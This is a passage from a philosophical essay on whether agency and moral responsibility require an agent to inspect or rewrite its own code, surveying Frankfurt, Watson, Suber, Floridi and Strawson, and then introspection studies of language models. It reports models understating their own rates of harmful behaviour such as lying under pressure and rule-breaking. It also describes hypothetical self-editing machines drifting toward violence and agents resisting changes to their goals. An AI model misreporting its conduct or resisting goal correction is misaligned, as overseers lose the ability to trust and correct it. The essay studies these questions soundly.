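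Korsgaard's claim applies only to beings whose consciousness is reflective. If it applied to everything, the robot would not be acting when it turned into the ring road. A person needs such a conception in order to act because they can step back from their impulses and ask whether to endorse them. A creature that can't step back never faces that question, so it doesn't need an answer before it moves. Korsgaard's later book *Self-Constitution* explicitly extends agency to animals. As Kohler (2021) explains in *On Christine Korsgaard, Kantianism, and animals*, the book's standard for all agency, animal as well as human, is self-constitution, roughly an agent's making and keeping itself one self.

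The claim looks too strong even for people. A driver who brakes for a child doesn't reflect on the impulse first, and someone in an identity crisis can still make a cup of tea. A defender can say that the driver endorses braking implicitly, since they would endorse it if asked. That is plausible, but it makes endorsement a fact about what the driver would say later, and the braking is an action whether or not anyone asks.

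Korsgaard's argument implies that a machine able to inspect its motives also needs standards for judging them, which inspection alone doesn't supply. A robot that could question each of its aims but had no basis for accepting any of them might stop at the first junction and stay there, while a robot that couldn't reflect would keep driving.

### Machines that can edit their desires

If self-governance means having the will one wants, an agent that could install the right desires in itself would seem to be better at it than any human. The philosopher Peter Suber considers machines that are persons by any fair test and can read and revise their own source code in *Saving Machines From Themselves* (2002).

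An alcoholic who wants to stop wanting to drink usually knows what to do, since programmes such as Alcoholics Anonymous have had some success, but finds it hard to do day after day. For a machine that can edit its own code, working out which lines produce the craving could take long study, but the edit would then be "nearly clerical" and need no willpower. Suber concludes that if freedom is measured by how easily a being can bring its first-order desires into line with its second-order ones, such machines could be much freer than we are.

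But a machine that can edit itself will use that power to serve whichever desire is stronger. If its desire to drink is stronger than its desire to quit, it won't run the edit, even if it only has to press a button. Suber calls such a machine "reform-averse". It might even delete the desire to quit, because that desire makes it feel guilty. Machines are no better able than people to make the second-order desire to quit the stronger one in the first place.

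Suber also describes "desire surfing," in which a machine edits itself to pursue desire A and acquires desire B as a side effect. It then edits itself to pursue B and ends up with desire C. He sees no reason why this series should ever stop or avoid desires the machine would once have found abhorrent. A machine that set out to become more considerate might end up willing to use violence to advance its own ends.

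The realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues would never do this, because they foresee the results of each change and judge them by their present goals. Suber's machines can edit themselves with perfect precision but don't understand themselves well enough to predict the results. He expects this to be true of real machines for a long time, since reading a program is much easier than understanding a mind.

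Desire surfing may not always be bad. Suber points out that the machine consented to every step, and that plenty of sane adults have become people their younger selves would have deplored. Restoring the machine from a backup against its present wishes would be like "deprogramming" a Methodist who had become a Muslim. He allows an exception if desire B arose only because the machine made an error while modifying itself, since its later consent might then rest on a mistake. A machine could also protect itself beforehand by making each edit expire after a set time or by leaving instructions about when to restore it.

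Even a machine that can rewrite itself completely has little control over where it ends up if it drifts from one desire to the next. It lacks a stable view about which desires are worth having, and the ability to edit its own code can't provide one.

### Why the higher desire should win

Watson objected to Frankfurt's theory by asking why a second-order desire should have any special authority, given that it is just another desire. The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to win, so he now has three competing desires instead of two. He might also not care whether the second-order desire prevails, which would make him a wanton one level up. A third-order desire could support the second-order one, but then it would need support itself.

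Frankfurt anticipated the regress and replied that someone can commit to a desire so decisively that the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, leaving no question about them. A person who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to work needn't ask whether they want to want that. Watson thought Frankfurt was either ruling out further questions arbitrarily or conceding that commitment is what matters. If it is, a person can commit directly to a course of action, and the account doesn't need higher levels of desire.

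In later essays, Frankfurt compared the decision to stop at some order of desire to the decision to stop checking a sum. Someone who has checked a sum carefully can stop without being arbitrary, because they expect further checks to agree. He eventually held that a person identifies with a desire if they are satisfied with it, meaning they have no interest in changing it. This ends the regress, but a thermostat has no interest in changing either. Frankfurt therefore added that the satisfaction must come from how the person understands and evaluates their own condition, which brought in the evaluation that Watson had said was missing.

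Watson distinguishes between desiring something and valuing it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, but she gives the urge no weight, so other considerations don't need to outweigh it. An agent's values, together with its beliefs, produce judgements about the best thing to do, while its motives are whatever actually moves it. For Watson, an agent is free to the extent that its values move it. People often fall short of this because appetites and passions can move them against their judgement.

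According to Watson, people deciding what to do usually start by asking which course of action is most worth taking, rather than which of their desires should win. An agent could answer that question and act on the answer without thinking about its own motives, so even self-governance may not require much introspection.

Eleonore Stump suggested a compromise in *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* (1988). She keeps Frankfurt's levels but holds that a second-order volition must come from reasoning that presents the first-order desire as good. This ties the higher desire to a judgement, as Watson wanted. But the reasoning may be hasty, invalid or unconscious, so the agent need not be able to observe it. One of her examples is a lecturer who, after reflection, wants to leave the room to teach a class, but whose superstition stops him from walking under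 a black cat asleep above the door.

Charles Taylor, in another essay in Watson's collection, distinguishes fitting desires together from rejecting a desire as unworthy. Someone who puts off lunch to go swimming is doing the first. Someone who refuses to run away because it would be cowardly is doing the second, even if running away wouldn't conflict with anything else they want. The robot fits desires together whenever it finishes a delivery before recharging, but as far as anyone can tell, it never rejects one as unworthy. This is the best account so far of why the robot might have a lesser kind of agency, and it doesn't depend on whether the robot can read its chip.

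Watson also argues that nobody can step back from all their values at once, because people can reject one value only by relying on others. Someone who set aside every value would have no basis for deciding anything. So even an agent that could override any of its motives would have to leave some in place each time it did so.

### Whether reflection makes things better

In *On Reflection* (2012), Hilary Kornblith doubts that reflection is as valuable as philosophers often assume. He argues that they turn to it because unreflective thought can go wrong, but reflection is more thought by the same mind and can go wrong in the same ways. If reflection also needs checking, the regress returns. Reflection may also make people more confident without making them more accurate.

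Reflecting on one's impulses can lead to more mistakes. Suppose that 10 of a person's next 100 impulses are bad, and that reflection stops 7 of those but also stops 9 of the 90 good ones. The person would then make 12 mistakes, acting on 3 bad impulses and suppressing 9 good ones, instead of the 10 they would make without reflecting. Whether reflection is still worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to act on a bad impulse than to suppress a good one.

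Reflection can help even if it is fallible, as long as its mistakes differ from those of the first judgment. Someone who waits until morning before sending an angry email will judge it in a different mood and perhaps with more facts. Reflection has this real but limited value in many decisions. That makes the ability worth wanting, but it is only a weak reason to think that nothing can act without it.

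Huckleberry Finn is a harder case for anyone who identifies the agent with its reflective side. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He resolves to turn Jim in, but when two armed men looking for runaways question him, he finds that he can't. He attributes this to weakness. On Frankfurt's theory, Huck looks like the unwilling addict, moved by a desire he wanted to lose. On Watson's, he acts against his own judgement.

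Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck deserves praise for what he does. On her account, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself through their time together, and he responds to that fact even though he can't state it as a reason. If she is right, Huck's mistake is in his reflection. A Huck with the power that Suber imagines could have deleted his sympathy in a moment and handed Jim over.

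A follower of Frankfurt could say that Huck does the right thing but doesn't govern himself, since self-governance depends on whether the motive he acts on is his own, not on whether it is good. This view is consistent, but it treats a doctrine Huck picked up from the people around him as more truly his own than his loyalty to his friend. (Later in the book, Huck tears up a letter to Jim's owner and decides he would rather go to hell. Frankfurt's account can explain that scene more easily, because a second-order volition needn't be a moral judgement.) Whichever view is right, Huck is plainly an agent when he lies to the two men.

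### What people know about their own choices

The argument about motives assumes that people can tell what motivates them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported experiments in which people couldn't identify what had influenced them. In one, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked about position directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

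In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then named products in various categories. Learning "ocean" and "moon" was meant to make them think of the detergent Tide, and such pairs roughly doubled how often students named the matching product. The students explained their answers in other ways, for example by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent. Nisbett and Wilson found that outside observers often gave much the same explanations as the participants. They concluded that people often explain their behaviour with common-sense theories about what influences people in general, rather than by observing what influenced them.

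Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about their sensations, feelings and plans, but denied mainly that people can observe the processes that produce them. In 1980 K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon added that reports are more reliable when people say what they are thinking during a task than when they explain afterwards why they did it.

The choice-blindness experiments go further, because they concern what people chose as well as why. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at once on only 13% of these trials. Even counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something,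 they detected no more than 26%. On the remaining trials, people explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the face they had rejected had.

In 2010 the same group repeated the trick in a supermarket with pairs of jams and teas, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. In 2012 they tried it on moral opinions. A hundred and sixty people filled in a survey on a clipboard that secretly reversed the wording of two statements they had rated. When they reviewed their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said.

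That last result is awkward for Watson's view, which identifies a person's values with the principles they would state in a cool and honest moment. These people were calm, had no reason to lie, and defended principles they had just rejected. This doesn't show that they had no values. Someone might hold a view about government surveillance loosely and still be unshakeable about looking after their children, and a survey of strangers in the street mostly picks up loosely held views. But if self-governance required reliable access to our motives, people would govern themselves much less often than they suppose.

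The shopper still chose the stockings on the right, and that choice was still the shopper's own action. If people remain agents when they are wrong about why they chose something, and sometimes about what they chose, then an agent doesn't need an accurate view of how it makes decisions.

### Education and habit

People do change themselves, however, and a defender might call this the human form of rewriting. For example, someone might join a running club hoping to come to enjoy running. If it works, they have made a lasting change to their decision procedure through their own actions, which fits the definition of rewriting.

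Suber leaves open whether education and habit count as deep or shallow changes. He notes that they can entrench a way of thinking so firmly that further education can't uproot it, but that surgery can reach structures they can't. He also describes the slow method as another way to get the same result. If years of meetings eventually change the alcoholic's brain, the alcoholic has reprogrammed it indirectly, through behaviour, and a machine could do the same without opening its own source code.

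The division between code and state is no firmer for neurons than it was for the two lawnmowers, so we can't rely on it to say that the runner has changed only their state. The relevant question is which ways of responding a person can acquire. Through practice, people can acquire even new aims, which the delivery robot's learning never gives it, though they do so slowly and can't always predict the result.

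That difference is valuable and supports the view that the runner has more agency than the robot, but it doesn't depend on access to code. Suppose the robot's makers left its program on the read-only chip but moved its ranking of speed and quiet into writable memory, where complaints from residents could adjust it. If the robot could also predict how complaints would change its ranking, and chose to work near the hospital for a month *because* it would come to care more about quiet, it would be doing roughly what the runner does.

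## Whether rewriting its code makes a system responsible for its acts

Suppose the robot that worked near the hospital comes to give quiet so much weight that it takes a long detour and delivers a patient's medicine too late. People would ask whether to blame the robot, its makers or both. Some writers on machine ethics think the answer depends partly on whether the robot can change the rules that determine what it does. Their version of the argument for self-access is about moral agency, meaning whether a system's acts can be right or wrong.

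### Three criteria for an agent

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that a machine can be a moral agent without having free will, mental states or responsibility. They say that an agent must meet three criteria:

1. Interactivity: it responds to its environment by changing its state.
2. Autonomy: it can also change its state without any stimulus.
3. Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

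Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, applies these three criteria to things that an observer watches through a video camera for 30 seconds. A rock meets none of them, and a person meets all three. A postbox is only interactive. A pendulum is only autonomous, so "autonomy" here means far less than self-governance.

On this account, an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. Floridi imagines two hospital carers, H and W, one a human and the other a program. Both monitor patients, make flexible decisions and revise their procedures when treatments fail. H kills a patient and W cures one. An observer who sees only what they do can't tell which is the human. Floridi concludes that if the human is a moral agent, the program is one too.

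### Levels of abstraction

Adaptability sounds like rewriting and raises the same difficulty, since any machine that changes its rules can also be described as following one fixed rule. Floridi and Sanders deal with this by making agency relative to a level of abstraction, the set of features an observer takes into account.

Their example is Menace, a machine for learning noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes in 1961. It has 304 boxes, one for each position it might face, and each box holds coloured beads that stand for the legal moves. The operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. After the game, the operator removes the beads Menace played if it lost, doubles them if it drew, and replaces each with four if it won. Suppose a box holds one red bead and one blue, so Menace plays red half the time. If it plays red and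 wins, the box will hold four red beads and one blue, and Menace will play red with probability 4/5 the next time it reaches that position.

Someone who watches a single game can't see Menace learn, but over a whole tournament they can see its way of choosing moves change. At that level, it is adaptable and counts as an agent. Someone who can also see the boxes and the operator's instructions finds a fixed rule for adding and removing beads. At that level, Floridi says, Menace isn't adaptable and isn't an agent.

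The same goes for an email filter that learns its user's preferences. Floridi counts it as an agent because its users can't see its code. It seems to follow that if the company published the code, the filter would stop being an agent for anyone who read it, even though the filter itself had not changed. Floridi answers that people choose a level of abstraction for a purpose, and that the purpose needs justifying. Even so, this test depends on what an *observer* can inspect, so it doesn't support the idea that the filter must be able to inspect or rewrite itself.

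Floridi also warns against denying that something is a moral agent merely because we can, at some level, trace its behaviour to a designer. By similar reasoning, neuroscience might one day force us to conclude that people aren't moral agents either. This is a good point, but it also counts against the adaptability test, since a brain that obeys fixed physical laws follows an unchanging rule too.

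Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, objects that no level of abstraction is the natural one, and that the level Floridi and Sanders use for moral agency is too artificial and too simple. He finds their examples especially problematic. The thermostats in Floridi's book show why. An ordinary thermostat is adaptable when seen through a video camera, but a hospital thermostat that also monitors the patients is not, at the level chosen for it.

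### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi calls an agent *accountable* for some good or evil if the agent is its source, and *responsible* if the agent deserves praise or blame for it. He doesn't claim that machines deserve blame. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is the source of a good action, but to the dog the search is a game. Oedipus tried not to kill his father and did so anyway, which on Floridi's reading makes him accountable but not responsible.

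In these terms, the delivery robot might be accountable for the late medicine while its makers were responsible for its design. So even if rewriting its code made the robot a moral agent, it wouldn't make it blameworthy.

We can then ask what accountability adds. Floridi says we can re-engineer a machine that causes harm instead of punishing it, and compares this to raising a river's banks to prevent a flood. A river isn't a moral agent, though, and we can work out how to prevent a flood without calling it one. Floridi's best reply is that parents correct small children in moral terms before the children are old enough to be responsible. But parents do this partly because the children will grow up to be responsible, and nobody expects an email filter to become responsible.

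### Tables that a machine can modify

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, reply to Floridi and Sanders from the point of view of the people who build artificial agents. They describe the system as controlled by a table that gives its action and next state for each combination of current state and input. They distinguish the designer's view of the system, which includes this table, from the user's view, which includes only the system's behaviour.

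"The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents" (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2008) distinguishes between machines controlled by tables they can't modify, can modify, and can modify fully. Its first claim is that a machine with an unmodifiable table, when seen from the designer's view, is clearly not a moral agent, and that its designer bears full responsibility for what it does. This is about as close as any published work comes to saying that a system must be able to rewrite itself to be a moral agent.

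The claim is hard to reconcile with the two lawnmowers. The self-editing mower has a table with two rows, one for grass and one for fence, and can modify the second. The mower with the flag has four rows and can't modify any of them. Nobody thinks either mower is a moral agent, but two more capable machines could differ in the same way. It would be strange if only one of them could do wrong, when both would always do the same things for essentially the same reasons.

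The second claim Grodzinsky and colleagues make is that a machine's designer keeps "strong moral responsibility" even if the machine has a fully modifiable table, can learn, has a form of intentionality and meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions. This weakens the idea that responsibility depends on rewriting. If the power to rewrite itself transferred responsibility to a machine, one would expect the designer of a machine with complete power to have little left, but in their account the designer's responsibility only falls from full to strong.

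However, responsibility isn't a fixed quantity, and two people who push a car off a cliff together can each be fully to blame. So the machine might gain some responsibility even if its designer lost none, but showing that it does would take a separate argument. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) goes further and treats responsibility as a role that people and machines share within a larger system, rather than as a trait of any individual. A hospital could presumably give a robot such a role whether or not the robot could rewrite its own code.

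### Following the rules back to their source

*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015) offers a reason why designers would stay responsible for a machine that rewrites itself. It defines a moral agent as something that deserves praise or blame, a stricter definition than Floridi's. Its test for moral agency traces who or what supplied the system's rules, then who or what supplied that supplier's rules, and so on. If every such chain leads to human beings outside the system after a finite number of steps, the system isn't a moral agent, and those human beings are responsible for it.

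A mousetrap fails the test. The paper argues that self-modifying code fails too, because in existing examples the part that makes the modifications stays as the programmer wrote it. One can therefore divide the machine into a part whose table changes and a part that makes those changes but has a fixed table of its own. Learning programs fail because a person wrote the rule by which they learn.

The paper also considers whether responsibility might dwindle over many generations of machines building other machines. It argues that if the last machine builds an ordinary mousetrap, the number of machines in between makes no difference to the mousetrap, so the people at the start are still responsible for it. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap" because nobody can predict what they will do. The paper gives a similar reply to him, that people who choose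 to build or use an unpredictable machine are responsible for taking that risk.

The proposed way to pass the test is for program A to write program B, which then rewrites A so thoroughly that none of A's original rules remain. Tracing the origin of A's rules then leads to B, and from there back to A. The paper calls this possible in principle but beyond foreseeable technology.

The loop disappears, though, if we date the versions. Say a programmer writes A on Monday, A writes B on Tuesday, and B rewrites A on Wednesday. Wednesday's A got its rules from B, B got them from Monday's A, and Monday's A got them from the programmer. Overwriting the original rules destroys the evidence of where the later rules came from, but doesn't change their origin.

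The test is also hard to apply to people. To avoid ruling out a sane adult, the paper proposes that she is one of the suppliers of her own rules. That may be true, but she didn't help supply the first rules she had as a baby. If she can count as a supplier because she later revised them, it isn't obvious why a robot that revises its rules can't count as one too.

### Strawson's regress

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that this problem has no solution for anyone. What he calls the Basic Argument runs roughly as follows:

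1. When you act for a reason, what you do depends on how you are, mentally speaking.
2. So to be truly responsible for what you do, you must be truly responsible for how you are, at least in some mental respects.
3. To be truly responsible for how you are, you must have chosen to be that way.
4. You can make such a choice only if you already have some principles of choice, such as preferences or values.
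5. So you must have chosen those principles too, using earlier principles, and so on without end.

Strawson argues that nobody is truly responsible for anything, because true responsibility would require completing an infinite series of choices, which nobody can do. He means the kind of responsibility that would make it at least intelligible to say that someone justly deserved eternal torment in hell or bliss in heaven.

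He accepts that people can change themselves. But how they try to change, and how far they succeed, depends on what heredity and experience have already made them. Chance doesn't make them responsible either, since nobody is responsible for a random event in their brain.

A robot that rewrites itself faces the same regress, since each rewrite depends on the version that made it, and the makers wrote the first version. Being able to rewrite itself therefore wouldn't make it ultimately responsible. People didn't choose their starting points either, so the robot is no worse off than they are. Strawson describes someone on the steps of a shop with their last ten-pound note, who can buy a cake or put the money in an Oxfam tin. He says they will feel entirely free to choose, even if they accept his argument.

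Most people who reject the conclusion will want to reject step 2. Someone whose upbringing made them generous still seems to deserve thanks for giving the money to Oxfam. But step 2 is very similar to the claim that a system controls its conduct only if it controls its decision procedure. If responsibility requires choosing one's own nature, rewriting its code can't make a system responsible, and if responsibility doesn't require this, a system that can't rewrite itself might still be responsible.

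### Owning one's motives

An intermediate position is that an agent needn't have chosen its motives but must have acquired them in the right way. The philosopher Alfred Mele argued for this in 1995 with a story about two philosophers. Ann loves working hard. Beth doesn't, so her dean has scientists secretly alter her mind until her values match Ann's. Beth now works just as hard and wholeheartedly approves of doing so. Many people feel that Ann's devotion to work is her own and that Beth's isn't, even though their values now match.

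Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson denied that the history of a person's motives matters in itself to responsibility. They held that responsibility depends on how those motives fit together now. A designed machine with the right kind of motives could therefore be responsible even if it had never rewritten its own code.

Others think that history does matter but disagree about whether a designed agent can be responsible. In another of Mele's stories, a powerful being called Diana assembles a fertilised egg so that the person who grows from it, Ernie, will perform a certain action thirty years later. John Martin Fischer thinks that Beth isn't responsible but Ernie can be, since nobody replaced any values that Ernie already had. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä think that machines can't be responsible because their designers gave them their goals.

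In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) proposes that an agent isn't responsible for an action if the causal source of the action is something that *another agent* did. This would explain why neither Beth nor Ernie is responsible. The causal source is, roughly, the factor that most reliably makes the difference to whether the action happens. Ordinary upbringing doesn't usually count, because what parents do is seldom the best predictor of what their adult children will do.

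Rewriting its own code may or may not help a system meet this condition. Suppose a robot's makers program it to rewrite itself after a month so that it prefers quiet to speed. The robot changes its own goals, but the makers' decision is still the causal source of its preference. A second robot can't change its code, but it spends ten years measuring how its noise affects patients' sleep and comes to give quiet a weight that its makers never foresaw. One could still argue that the makers are the source, because they chose how it learns, but its preference seems to be more its own than the first robot's is.

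Mele also imagined a version of Beth whose values change because she passes through an electrical field. She would meet the condition because no other agent is involved, yet her new values seem no more her own than if another agent had changed them. This suggests that the involvement of another agent isn't all that matters. It may also matter whether the change used her judgement, which the ability to change oneself doesn't guarantee.

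Gudmunsen concludes that designed systems generally aren't autonomous, though some special kinds of design might avoid the problem. He thinks the most promising way to get artificial moral agents is to let them evolve. *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* rejects evolutionary computing because a programmer specifies how the candidates vary and which ones survive. The disagreement is about whether responsibility depends on who set up the process or on whose choices best explain the result. The second test seems better, since parents also start a process without choosing most of the result. Neither test requires an evolved system to be able to rewrite itself.

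In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility. How hard it would be to build a responsible agent depends on which theory is right.

### Agents that revise their values by reasoning

One proposal is to build "free agents", AI systems that rely on their own judgement. On this view, a machine that perfectly follows the rule "do not harm any human" relies on its designers' understanding of good and bad, rather than on any understanding of its own. A free agent would start with values that its designers chose, but it would learn to reason from experience and then apply that reasoning to those values.

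In a toy version, the agent has a map of the situations it can reach and a number for how good each one is. It tends to move towards situations with high numbers. Occasionally it stops to reason, and may then change the numbers. In another version, someone tells a language model how its makers trained it, asks what training objective would make its answers more ethical, and uses the reply to train a new model. They can then ask the new model the same question.

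A free agent wouldn't have to rewrite its code in any obvious sense, because the numbers could be stored in ordinary memory. A critic asked how such an agent differed from a machine with fixed goals. The proposal's author conceded that the whole process could in theory be described as pursuing a single fixed goal, but thought it more useful to describe the goals as changing.

The agent also needs something to make it act on its conclusions. An agent that judges every change by its present goals will usually refuse to change those goals, so one version of the design adds a mechanism that detects when the agent's actions conflict with its beliefs about value and corrects the actions. Strawson's regress applies to this mechanism too, because the designers supply it, just as they supply the starting values.

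The most important objection is that an agent's starting values may still matter most. A critic compared free agents to sociopaths who use what they learn about other people's feelings to manipulate them better. More reasoning wouldn't necessarily make such an agent kinder. The author expected free agents with different starting values to converge somewhat, but didn't know how much and wanted experiments to find out.

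Such experiments would have to settle whether an agent's starting values still matter after it has revised them many times. Suppose two agents give other people's welfare weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each round of reasoning moves both weights halfway towards 0.8, the gap between them halves each time and is about 0.0002 after ten rounds. But suppose each agent finds arguments convincing when they suit the values it already has, so that weights above 0.5 move halfway to 1 and weights below 0.5 move halfway to 0. After two rounds the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The agents revise their values equally often in both cases, but the designers' choice of starting values stops mattering only in the first.

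What an agent encounters also matters. In the proposal, an unlucky free agent is like Alfred, a man who grows up in a cult that censors every outside idea and teaches him its own faulty ways of reasoning. Alfred has an ordinary human mind and can revise his beliefs about what is valuable, but he does so using the standards the cult gave him.

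## What current AI systems can inspect and change in themselves

The parts of an AI agent based on a language model are easier to tell apart than Alfred's values and ways of reasoning, which are both somewhere in his brain, though nobody could point to either. Engineers can decide separately which parts the agent may read and which it may change.

### The parts of a language-model agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A short program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. How the network processes text depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. As it runs, it computes activations, temporary numbers that each layer passes to the next.

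The context is the text the network receives. It contains instructions, the conversation so far, the model's own earlier output and the results of any tools used. An ordinary program called the scaffold puts this text together. It also carries out commands in the model's output, such as opening a file or running a test, and adds the results to the context. Many agents can also save notes, or instructions for a task ("skills"), which the scaffold loads in later sessions.

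Zhang and colleagues sort self-improving systems by which of four layers they modify: the context, the memory and skills, the weights, or the scaffold's code. The table adds the activations to these four and shows what an agent can usually do with each in ordinary use.

| Part | Can the agent read it? | Can the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | No |
| Activations | Only in small part, if at all | They change with every token |
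| Context | Yes | Yes, by adding to it |
| Notes and skills | Yes | Yes |
| Scaffold | Sometimes, if it can open the files | Seldom |

Engineers mostly choose what a current AI system can inspect and change in itself. Someone could run a model with downloadable weights on a computer where it can open the file that contains them. It wouldn't learn much from reading the file. Listing 70 billion weights would take at least 70 billion tokens, and a context of a million tokens would hold less than 0.002% of the list. The model would also have to work out what the numbers do, which is harder.

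*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* divides an agent into fixed elements, transient elements that don't last between episodes, and learned elements. It counts weights as learned and activations as transient. Once a company stops training a model and deploys it, though, the weights are fixed, and whatever the agent learns afterwards has to go into its context or notes.

A language model can follow instructions it finds in its context, so the agent is more like the robot with an interpreter on its chip and a planner in ordinary memory than like the delivery robot. Its weights correspond to the interpreter, and its notes correspond to the planner rather than to traffic records. If the agent saves the note "run all the tests before reporting that a bug is fixed", it may behave differently for months with the same weights. Whether that is rewriting its code or updating its state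 again depends on which part one calls the program.

### Pursuing goals with frozen weights

If an agent needed access to its weights to pursue goals, agents without that access should do badly at tasks where each step depends on the last. SWE-bench, for example, consists of real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, the agent has to find the code responsible and change it so that a set of tests passes.

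*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an agent built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a scaffold with only two tools, a command line and a file editor. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that this agent solved 20.0% of a selection of SWE-bench problems, and that a 2026 agent scored 78.3% on a different set of problems. The 2026 agent used a fairly small Qwen model, and its designers improved the scaffold rather than the weights.

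An agent solving such a problem often tries a fix, reads the error message and tries something else. The message goes into its context, so the agent can adapt without changing its weights. Even if a frozen network alone fails Kenton and colleagues' test, the running agent passes it for any effect of its actions that it can read about. Access to the weights therefore doesn't seem necessary for minimal agency.

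### Predicting one's own behaviour

Experiments on language models have mostly tested two kinds of inspection: predicting one's own behaviour and monitoring one's current internal activity.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second character of their reply to a given prompt. A second model was then trained on the first model's behaviour and asked the same questions about the first model. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o.

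A model might predict its own reply by running part of the computation that would produce it and reading off the answer, which would give it an advantage over an outsider. But the advantage didn't extend to longer outputs, and the models needed special training to show it clearly.

One weakness of this comparison is that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so each might predict itself better simply because nothing else resembles it as closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, addressed this by including nearly identical models, such as two copies of one model trained from different random starting values.

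They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences like "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". For each pair they calculated how strongly the model favoured the first sentence, using the probabilities it assigned to the two:

direct preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

Song and colleagues also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a very similar model. More similar models predicted each other better, but after controlling for similarity, being the same model gave no extra advantage. Even a model's match with itself was weak, with a correlation no higher than 0.25. A second experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result.

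These models had no training in describing themselves, so the study doesn't directly contradict Binder and colleagues. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites another result that fits with theirs, that training a model to explain its own behaviour takes much less data than training it to explain another model's. Perhaps models have some information about themselves that they don't use unless training teaches them to.

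*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is a larger study of behaviour that matters more to users. It used nine evaluations of things like bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. In one, a user objects after a model answers exam questions correctly. The researchers measured how often the model gave in on each subject and asked it to predict those rates. They scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

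| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
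| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

The 12 entries in the study included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Asking the other models about themselves was a better way to predict a model's behaviour than asking that model about itself. Newer and larger models were no better at identifying what was distinctive about their own behaviour.

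Models differed a great deal in evaluations on following rules while using tools. In some other evaluations they behaved alike, as their similar training might suggest, so there was little to know about each one. The self-reports were also biased. Where a high rate was harmful, models gave rates 0.15 lower on average for themselves than for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Blandfort and Pawar then trained models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the trained model was partly describing its earlier behaviour. An agent that rewrote itself to know itself better could have the same problem, and would have to check whether its new self-model described the new version or the old one.

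### Detecting a change inside the network

To test whether a model can monitor its current activity, an experimenter has to know what that activity is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this by adding a known pattern to the model's activity. Lindsey works at Anthropic and used its Claude models.

Lindsey first recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations after the same request about other words. The result is a vector, a list of numbers, that roughly represents the concept of bread. Adding a multiple of it to the activations in a layer gives

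h′ = h + αv

where h is the layer's original activations, v is the vector and α is the strength of the injection. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" in this way, asked whether it detected one, and injected a concept on some trials but not others.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before using the word for the injected concept, and named the concept correctly. If the model had used the word first, it could have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Across 100 trials without an injection, the Claude models in public use never reported one.

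To test whether the injections merely made the models more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was obviously no, and found no increase in yes answers. Sometimes an injection affected the model's words without the model detecting it. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied any injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

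A second experiment resembles the choice-blindness studies, in which people defended choices they hadn't made. Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", as if it were the model's answer. When asked about the word afterwards, the model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that answer, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. This suggests that the model was checking the word against a trace of its earlier activity, and that altering the trace could make the check give the wrong result.

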